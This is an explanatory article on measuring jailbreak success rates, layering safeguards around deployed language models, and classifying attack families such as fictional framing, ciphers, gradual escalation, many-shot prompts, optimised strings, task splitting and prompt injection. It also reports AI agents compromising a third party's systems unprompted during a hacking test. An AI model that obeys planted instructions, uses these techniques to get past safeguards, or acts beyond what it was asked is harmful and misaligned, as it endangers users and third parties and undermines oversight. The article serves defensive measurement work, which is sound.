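# Measuring attack success rates and layering defences in language models as new jailbreaks keep appearing

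## Background: jailbreaks and the safeguards around a deployed model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to do something its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. Usually the attacker wants help with serious harm, such as code for breaking into other people's computers or laboratory advice on a dangerous pathogen. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add further checks around the models, but people keep finding ways past both. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". Much of the practical work therefore goes into measuring how often attacks succeed, repeating those measurements as models and attacks change, and layering imperfect safeguards so that an attacker who beats one still faces others.

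### What a chat model does with a request

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns subjects such as chemistry and programming, and then on example conversations and graded answers until it behaves like an assistant.

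When a user types a question into a chat product, the software assembles one long text and sends it to the model. The text starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the product. This is followed by the conversation so far and the new message, along with any documents or web pages the model has fetched. The model continues this text, and the continuation is the answer. Many products now run the model as an agent, so the continuation can also be a command to open a page, run some code or send an email.

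All of this reaches the model through one channel. The software marks where each part begins, but the marks matter only because the model has been trained to treat the parts differently. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI described the order of authority it trains its models to follow. Hard rules come first, and neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override them. Defaults come next, and both groups can change them. If a user asks for a rude, joking takedown of himself, the model should write it, because his request outranks the default against abuse. The model should still refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard rule outranks that request. OpenAI presents this order as a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

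The system prompt can shift behaviour within those limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests in which safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations.

### Why a capable model needs restraint

A company's security staff may ask a model to search their code for flaws, and a criminal may want the same search. Knowledge that serves both is called "dual use". In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic sorted requests into four bands, with ransomware and other plainly destructive work at one end and debugging and patching at the other. Requests in the band next to ransomware are hard to judge. They include writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and testing a network by breaking into it, which professionals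 do every day with permission. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it, and a model can seldom check either from the text of a request.

The capabilities at stake are considerable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that in tests Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on a test build in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That result covers written plans, not the ability to carry them out in a laboratory.

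Safeguards can make a large difference to what people can do with a deployed model, as Anthropic's strongest models show. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users with looser safeguards, and Fable 5.1 goes to everyone with stricter ones. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, the model produced full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, though the test set-up left out the browser's own sandbox. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older, weaker model, and Anthropic puts Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks at nearly the level of that older model. A jailbreak of Fable 5.1 is an attempt to get around the stricter safeguards that separate it from Mythos 5.1.

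### One request, from account to archive

Suppose someone asks a model to turn a recently announced flaw in common server software into a tool for breaking into a firm's network. A well-defended system has roughly the safeguards described below, though developers arrange them differently and not all use every one.

Account checks come first, and the person may not have typed a request yet. They use only information about the person, such as payment details, any record of earlier trouble, and perhaps a verified identity or employer. They determine which model and which level of safeguards the account gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk, with advanced security work open at first only to a small group of testers. Account checks are the only layer that can directly assess who is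 asking and with what authority, but anyone who steals a trusted account gets its privileges.

The message then goes to an input filter, a separate check that runs before the model answers. Most input filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and disallowed. The filter checks the request, and often the earlier conversation, and can pass the message on, block it, or divert it to a weaker model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses two stages that are not strictly input filters. A probe, which is a simple detector attached to the model's internal computations, screens all traffic. Anything it flags as cyber-related goes to a second language model, which uses the probe's result to help determine whether to block the conversation.

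Filters sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and sometimes miss dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts many false positives on purpose. It sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, a range it calls the "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When the company tightened a Fable 5 classifier in June 2026, the new version flagged ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

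If the request gets through, it reaches the model, where the safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model works from the whole assembled text, including the system prompt and attached files, and has more options than a filter. It can decline outright, or it can explain the flaw and how to repair it while leaving out the attack tool. But as OpenAI points out, the model rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent. Refusal is also a learned tendency that unusual wording can sometimes defeat.

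An output filter checks the answer before the user receives it and can withhold it or cut it short. This catches some requests that looked innocent, because the answer may reveal what the request disguised, although an attacker can try to disguise the answer too. With an agent, the filter also has to judge actions, since a command that deletes files may do its damage before anyone reads the reply.

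The last safeguard is review after the conversation ends. Automated systems and staff search the logs for patterns across many sessions. The model has already answered by then, but they can close the account and use what they find to improve the filters. Looking across sessions matters because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look acceptable. Anthropic hired the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the firm did not get a complete working exploit from that model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, and in 10 of them the testers had split the job into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows.

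OpenAI relies on this slower kind of defence for biological weapons. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it hypothesises that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives the company repeated chances to refuse, block or ban. This reasoning is plausible for attackers who need that much help, but less reassuring where a single output is enough.

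### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attack work, Davies contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a "recipe" that consistently gets accurate, harmful information out of a model over the many exchanges a real project takes. Our imagined intruder needs to get into the network, move around in it and avoid detection, and with narrow jailbreaks he may have to find a new one for each step.

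Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets a request past the classifiers but only into the safety margin. It includes in this category a technique that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 and that led to a temporary suspension of Fable 5. The technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the demonstration task to a range of other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. A developer has reasons to rate a break in its own product as minor, but outsiders can at least repeat the comparison with weaker models. Some tricks fall outside the subject, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

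Prompt injection exploits the single channel described earlier. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message contains an instruction to forward the user's contracts to a stranger, and the assistant forwards them. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here and may never find out. The defences also differ, because forwarding a contract is an ordinary action that a filter for dangerous content would not flag. OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override instructions that rank above theirs. The term here covers only planted instructions, which OpenAI calls "indirect".

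### Who attacks, and what they hold

Whether a set of safeguards is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can put in. For biology, OpenAI uses one threat model in which a novice pursues a known pathogen and a more demanding one in which an expert pursues a new pathogen. The actors it considers range from lone individuals to state programmes. Safeguards that permanently stop the novice might delay the expert by only a few days.

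The problem of safeguarding a model depends most on the attacker's access to it. Customers of a commercial model normally have black-box access, which means they send prompts and get answers while the model and its filters run on the developer's machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The UK AI Security Institute explains that basic techniques then cheaply remove the trained refusals, that the person running the copy can disable the filters, and that the developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts. Early evidence suggests that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data keeps a model from acquiring the dangerous skill, though how well this works in practice remains unclear. Some services fall in between, such as those that let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. The discussion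 below covers attackers who can only send prompts.

A model can also cause harm without an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classifies risks partly by who intends harm. In misuse, which includes jailbreaks, a user deliberately directs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the model knowingly acts against the developer's intent. In a mistake, neither the user nor the model intends harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. The paper acknowledges that real cases can mix these categories. Prompt injection fits its definition of misuse poorly, because the person who intends harm is not the user.

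OpenAI describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents compromised a third party's systems during a hacking test. No malicious user had asked them to, so refusing malicious requests more reliably would not have addressed the cause. For Astra, the company added a separate monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. A jailbreak success rate is a poor measure of this risk, because a model that resists jailbreaks could still take harmful actions that no user requested.

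### Two questions

The UK AI Security Institute, whose trends report covers models released up to October 2025, found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions. The testers found universal jailbreaks for two of them. For the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found none below an estimated cost of $14,000, though an attacker with more money or a better idea might still succeed.

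Resistance to jailbreaks is a matter of degree, so a tester measuring it has to decide which harmful requests to try, how many attempts to allow, what counts as success and which parts of the system to switch on. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card on the main model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production, so those scores describe only one layer. Because every safeguard sometimes fails, developers usually rely on defence in depth, which means placing several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them to do harm. How well this works depends on whether an attack that beats one safeguard tends to beat the others too.

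## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose a tester disguises 200 harmful requests with a jailbreak and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 12%. This means the attack succeeded on 24 of those 200 requests, according to the judge that scored them. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how often the attack works on this model or whether the model is safer than a rival. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must hold before an ASR can support such conclusions.

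### The definition

They define a jailbreak test by its threat model, which has three components. The goal distribution, D, gives the harmful requests that attackers might want answered and how likely each one is. The conditions, C, cover the attacker's access, information and resources, such as whether he can tune the attack on the target model or has to develop it on another. The success criterion, s, takes a response and a goal, and returns 1 if the response is something the developer wanted to prevent and 0 otherwise.

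The criterion s is an ideal. For a company's usage policy, it might be the ruling of an expert who has checked the response against the policy, but expert rulings are too slow and expensive for many thousands of responses. Testers therefore approximate s with a judge, J, which also returns 1 or 0, and replace the distribution D with a finite list of goals. They also need a rule for combining results, because an attacker may collect several responses to the same goal. Under a "one-shot" rule, the tester draws one response per goal. Under a "top 1 of K" rule, a goal counts as a success if any of K responses succeeds.

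With the one-shot rule, the quantity of interest is the attack success probability:

α = Pr[ s(R, g) = 1 ]

Here g is a random goal from D, and R is the model's response to the attack on that goal. The tester observes the ASR instead:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, gᵢ)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the n goals on the list for which the judge returned 1. It is an estimate of α, which statisticians call the estimand. With the top 1 of K rule, each goal adds 1 to the sum if any of its K responses passes. The ASR is therefore still a share of goals rather than of attacks, and it cannot fall as K grows.

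### When two rates are comparable

A drug trial has the same structure. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. The doctors care about future patients, so they treat both figures as estimates. They also wouldn't compare two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers often make the equivalent mistake. They ask for conceptual coherence (the two underlying quantities are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each ASR measures its quantity accurately). Significance tests can't fix a comparison that lacks either one, because they account only for chance variation.

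Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how randomly a model picks its next token. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the paper reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for GCG, an earlier attack that appends a computer-optimised string to the request. Huang's team generated 392 responses per goal for their own attack and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, but scored only one response per goal for GCG. An attack that works on only 1% of independent tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap between 89% and 31% cannot show which attack is better.

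A large 2024 comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues had a similar flaw. They tried 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per goal but sent the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and got an ASR of 83%. In Chu's comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable either, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from the extra tries.

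Comparing attack success rates across kinds of harm can also mislead. If a model complies with 60% of requests about fraud and 20% of requests about weapons, the fraud requests may have been milder. The comparison is sound when the requests reflect what users send, because the rates then describe how the model behaves in use.

A model can score badly on a jailbreak test by answering requests it was right to answer, if the test includes such requests. Chu's team wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major providers, but between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded without a jailbreak. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. For requests about political activities, Chu's team reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in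 this category against OpenAI's policy at the time and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable.

### Who decides what counts as a success

The judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded, can also make the measurement invalid. The simplest judge is a phrase check, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal such as "I cannot help". Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled responses, general language models with written grading instructions ("model judges"), and people. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the classifier or grading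 prompt they used.

To test how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues gave identical responses to eight judges. The responses came from GCG attacks on two older Llama models, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 by hand. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of goals for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, partly because it reads only the response and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used 2024 benchmark, gave Llama 3 the lower rate, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote, though the difference between the two models' rates could have been due to chance. A paper that used only one of these judges could therefore have named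 either model as the safer one.

The cutoff for counting an attack as successful can matter as much as the choice of judge. One model judge in the experiment scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

In some of these disagreements, neither side is wrong. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent and two treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether the model did what was asked and judging whether the output could cause harm. Their own labels use both criteria, depending on severity. Instructions for weapons or hacking count as a success even if they wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. Another annotator could reasonably choose different criteria,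 so an ASR has no correct value until someone specifies which ones to use.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once the criterion is fixed, a tester can measure how often a judge departs from it. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 responses from a HarmBench data set, treating the majority view of three annotators as correct. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.

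These two numbers determine how the observed rate relates to the true one. The judge catches a share of all responses equal to the true rate times recall. That same share equals the observed rate times precision, since precision is the part of the flagged responses that is correct. Therefore:

observed rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

The last column of the table applies this formula to a true rate of 50%.

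| Judge | Precision | Recall | A true 50% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 58% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, as model judge | 0.810 | 0.648 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as model judge | 0.940 | 0.174 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as model judge | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last of these judges would rate a model as nearly secure even if half of all attacks on it succeeded. The three model judges were small open models using a single untuned prompt, so these results do not show that model judges in general miss most harm. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o with written criteria, also a model judge, came closest to the human labels.

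Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This works tolerably for the classifier, which misses little, but it cannot account for harmful responses that a low-recall judge misses. Precision also depends on how common real successes are. Gao's reported counts imply that about 45% of the 596 responses were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If the same classifier scored a well-defended model with a true rate of 5%, it would correctly flag about 4.9% of all responses and wrongly flag about 15.2%, giving an observed rate of about 20%. Only about a quarter of the flagged responses would be real successes. Multiplying 20% by the old precision of 0.835 would give about 17%, more than three times the true rate.

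False alarms matter most for the models that resist attacks best. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching scorers in most testing tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses as successes. With such a scorer, a model that resisted every attack would still have an attack success rate of about 30%.

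A better correction uses the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, because this does not automatically change with the number of real successes. The observed rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

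Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. In the example above, the formula gives the correct 5%. The tester has to estimate recall and the false-alarm rate from a sample labelled by people, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

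The formula amplifies small errors when the judge is poor. If recall is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 25%, the tester divides by 0.10, and a mistake of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate can shift the result by nearly ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that measuring a judge's errors once and applying the same correction to two models can create a false difference between them, because the judge may be more accurate on one model's style than on the other's.

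Chouldechova and colleagues show how this happens with a numerical example. Two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one system, the judge's recall is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.30, which produces an ASR of 60%. On the other, its recall is 0.76 and its false-alarm rate is 0.16, which produces an ASR of 46%, so the two ASRs are not comparable even though the judge is equally accurate on both systems. They also cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

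The judge's errors can also vary with the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. Four automated judges performed close to chance on a balanced subset. The title overstates the problem for a whole test run, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of a typical run. Still, every reported success is a flagged response, so errors among flagged responses directly affect claims about attacks.

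In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the Best-of-N attack had the highest raw attack success rate but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, so a tester who accepts the first flagged response gives the judge thousands of chances to flag one wrongly. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal before counting a success. Adding more judges helped less, since the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

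Judges can also be attacked. When Gao placed a polite refusal in front of otherwise unchanged harmful text, the three model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier almost never did. With access to the classifier's weights, though, Gao could compute strings that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. A careless or self-interested tester could therefore change a reported ASR substantially without changing how harmful the model's answers are.

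### Empty successes

A response can avoid refusing and still be useless to the attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this after trying to reproduce a published jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a claimed attack success rate (ASR) of 43% against GPT-4. The full answers they got were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

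They built a benchmark of 313 requests with checkable answers and a judge that scores usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

The StrongREJECT judge marks whether the model refused as 0 or 1, and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 overall, and so does a response that is neither specific nor convincing. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated from 0 to 1, the judge scored 0.01 higher than the human ratings on average, while a check for refusal phrases scored 0.48 higher. The phrase check also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues traced part of the problem to the jailbreaks, which often made the models of the time less capable as well as less likely to refuse.

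Phrase checks are still used despite this criticism, and a recent experiment shows how misleading they can be. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. They collected 100 responses to each request, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. A phrase check gave an ASR of 100%, because every request drew at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. A trained classifier gave 80%, a model judge using the StrongREJECT instructions gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

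The same study tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of cases under the phrase check and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one model and found that in 31 of 50, the model had translated the request back into English without answering it.

These judges can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. The trained classifier counted no successes for an attack built on nested fictional scenes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge gave it 37.3%. Nobody labelled all these responses independently, so the study doesn't show which judge was right. The StrongREJECT-style judge also ran on a different language model from the one that Souly and colleagues had checked against human judgements. Still, the 42% and 50% figures both indicate that plain repetition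 got real answers to many of the requests.

A general instruction such as "rate how harmful this is" leaves much to the judge's discretion. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a checklist for each request. It takes 200 requests from six existing data sets, revises most of the requests, and lists the things and actions that a useful answer to each would have to include, an average of 4.3 points per request. The judge only has to identify which points are present, and the score is the share it finds. The variance between different judge models' scores was at least 76% lower than with earlier methods. On a set of failed attacks in which the response only reworded the request, the HarmBench judge wrongly reported success 64% of the time and the checklist method 5%. Two experts who labelled 700 responses agreed with the main judge model about as often as they agreed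 with each other.

With this method, the best of ten jailbreaks averaged about 30%, although rates above 90% had been reported for some of them on earlier benchmarks. Part of the drop comes from removing empty successes, and part comes from measuring a different quantity. GuidedBench averages the share of points present, so a response that supplies half of them adds half a success, where an older benchmark might have counted it as a full one. By the standard of conceptual coherence, the two figures are therefore not directly comparable. The checklist also gives every point equal weight, so leaving out a minor detail lowers the score as much as leaving out an essential step.

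### Chance error

Even a perfect judge scores only a sample of goals. For the opening example, 24 successes out of 200, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%. Testers compute such an interval by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The familiar version takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This works badly near 0% and 100%, where jailbreak results often fall. The Wilson interval behaves better:

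centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a paper about attacks on models that also process images, reports 97 successes in 100 tries against GPT-5. The familiar formula for a confidence interval would give an upper limit above 100%, while the Wilson interval is 91.5% to 99.0%. Two rival attacks scored 96% and 92%, and their intervals overlap with this one, so 100 tries give little reason to prefer any of the three. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new attack led by at least 44 percentage points, which is far too much to be due to chance.

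When no attack succeeds in a test, the result only puts an upper bound on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%, so it satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a common list of 520 harmful requests. If none of the 520 succeeds, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about one success in 174 tries.

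How reassuring this is depends on how rare failures need to be. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 requests. Kaur still sees some value in clean results. A clean run of 520 is about 14 times more likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times more likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%.

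The rule also assumes that the judge detects every successful attack. If it detects only a fraction r of them (its recall), the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × r). If Gao's Qwen2.5-7B judge, which has a recall of 0.174, had scored the clean run, the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 3.3%.

Independence is hard to satisfy because lists of harmful requests contain near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench. Similar requests tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar requests and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which roughly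 doubles the bound.

When a model answers each request several times, the share of requests that produce harm can differ from the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 requests after drawing five responses to each. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of requests that can produce harm. The card does not include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 drawn, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

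Kaur argues that a whole campaign by human attackers is one trial, because they adjust each message in light of the last reply. This affects how to interpret the Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1, which yielded no complete exploit from that model alone. Dividing 3 by the firm's 6,500 requests would suggest a failure rate below 0.05%. If the work counts as a single campaign, the exact upper bound on that rate is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. The test is still informative because of the testers' skill and effort, which the number of requests does not measure.

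A clean result also means little if the attacks were too weak to break anything. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the weakness. If the attacks break that model nine times out of ten, their failure on a new model is some evidence that the new model lacks the weakness. Attacks that rarely break the reference model would probably fail on the new one even if it had the weakness.

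### Attacks outside the test

All these bounds apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the goals and attacks. Suppose the 520 clean trials used five attack families, and a sixth family that wasn't tested works half the time. The bound of 0.57% is still correct for attacks like those in the test, but if one real attack in ten comes from the sixth family, the real success rate is at least 5%. More trials with the original five families would lower the bound without testing the sixth.

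The bound extends to real use only if real attacks resemble the tested ones, and there is little evidence that they do. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the messages. But those messages came mostly from ordinary users, and a benchmark of attacks ought to differ from ordinary use. A better test would compare the benchmarks with messages from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of these. Even a good collection would date quickly, because attackers can copy any disguise that works, and a family of attacks missing from the test can account for much of real attacks a month later.

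## Attack families and why new ones keep appearing

A tester can add an attack family to a test only after somebody has found and described it. How often new families are found depends on how different an attack must be to count as a new family rather than a reworded old one.

### What makes a family

An attack family is a set of attacks that alter a request or a conversation in the same way and differ only in settings or wording. For example, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data is a family, and each language is a variant. The definition excludes the attacker's goal, because the same method can be used for requests about malware or pathogens.

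Attack families group jailbreaks by how the attacker disguises a goal, rather than by the category of harm the attacker wants. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that many deployed filters work from lists of harms, which help little while an attacker is still leading a long conversation towards the harmful request through harmless-looking steps. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 60 unaided and 71 when the instructions included a classification of techniques. The test contained no innocent conversations, so it did not measure whether the classification also increased false positives.

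In 2023, a website called JailbreakChat let users post jailbreak prompts and vote on them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of one popular entry, which ends in a placeholder where users paste whatever they want answered. A developer who blocks that exact text does not block the rest of its family, because anyone can reword the prompt.

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a classification of prompt injections that separates how an attacker builds the text from what the text requests, how it reaches the model and how the attacker found it. Under this classification, an email and a web page can carry the same attack. The grouping below is looser. It also treats the source of the instructions and the use of automated search as families, because a tester has to set up different experiments for them.

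Real attacks often belong to several families. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack a small Italian-English model, then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations using their own set of seven families. Conversations received about 1.7 labels on average.

### What attacks change

**Framing.** Many attacks leave the request readable but change its context. The user presents it as part of a novel, a role for the model to play or academic research, or claims an authority that would make it acceptable. About half of the students' conversations used role play or an invented setting. Persuasion is also a form of framing. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports Wharton School research suggesting that models may be vulnerable to many of the tactics that influence people.

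**Encoding and language.** The attacker disguises a request with a cipher, odd spelling or a rare language while keeping its meaning recoverable. The disguised request can fall outside the examples covered by refusal training, or be unreadable to a filter. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of them use ciphers. Among the students, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family, at 9.4%. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a cipher only works on a model capable enough to read it.

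An attacker can spread a jailbreak over several messages, starting with innocent questions and moving gradually towards the goal, so that each message goes only slightly further than the model's last answer. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, is the best-known method of this kind. A filter that reads only the latest message can miss the escalation.

Some attacks depend on how much text the model can take in at once. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Other attacks bury the harmful request in a large amount of distracting text.

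Some attacks use **wording found by automated search**. A program proposes a wording, tests it on a model, scores the result and revises the wording. GCG's optimised strings look like noise. Later programs use a second language model to write readable prompts, which may also belong to the framing or encoding families.

In **task splitting**, the attacker divides a forbidden job into parts that each look acceptable, then recombines them or has the model do so. Trajectory Labs mainly used this method against Fable 5.1.

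Prompt injection attacks differ from other families in the source of their instructions. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 planted instructions.

### From 2022 to late 2026

The table gives early public reports of each family, along with some later combinations. Several of the dates come from *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), which lists 32 attacks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Forum users may have tried some of these ideas before any paper described them.

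| Date | Report | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Text telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions | Source |
| Feb 2023 | Fictional settings, obfuscated words and split requests, described in one paper | Framing, encoding, splitting |
| Feb 2023 | Instructions planted in material that an application retrieves | Source |
| Jul 2023 | GCG's optimised strings | Automated search |
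| Oct 2023 | Translation into languages with little training data | Language |
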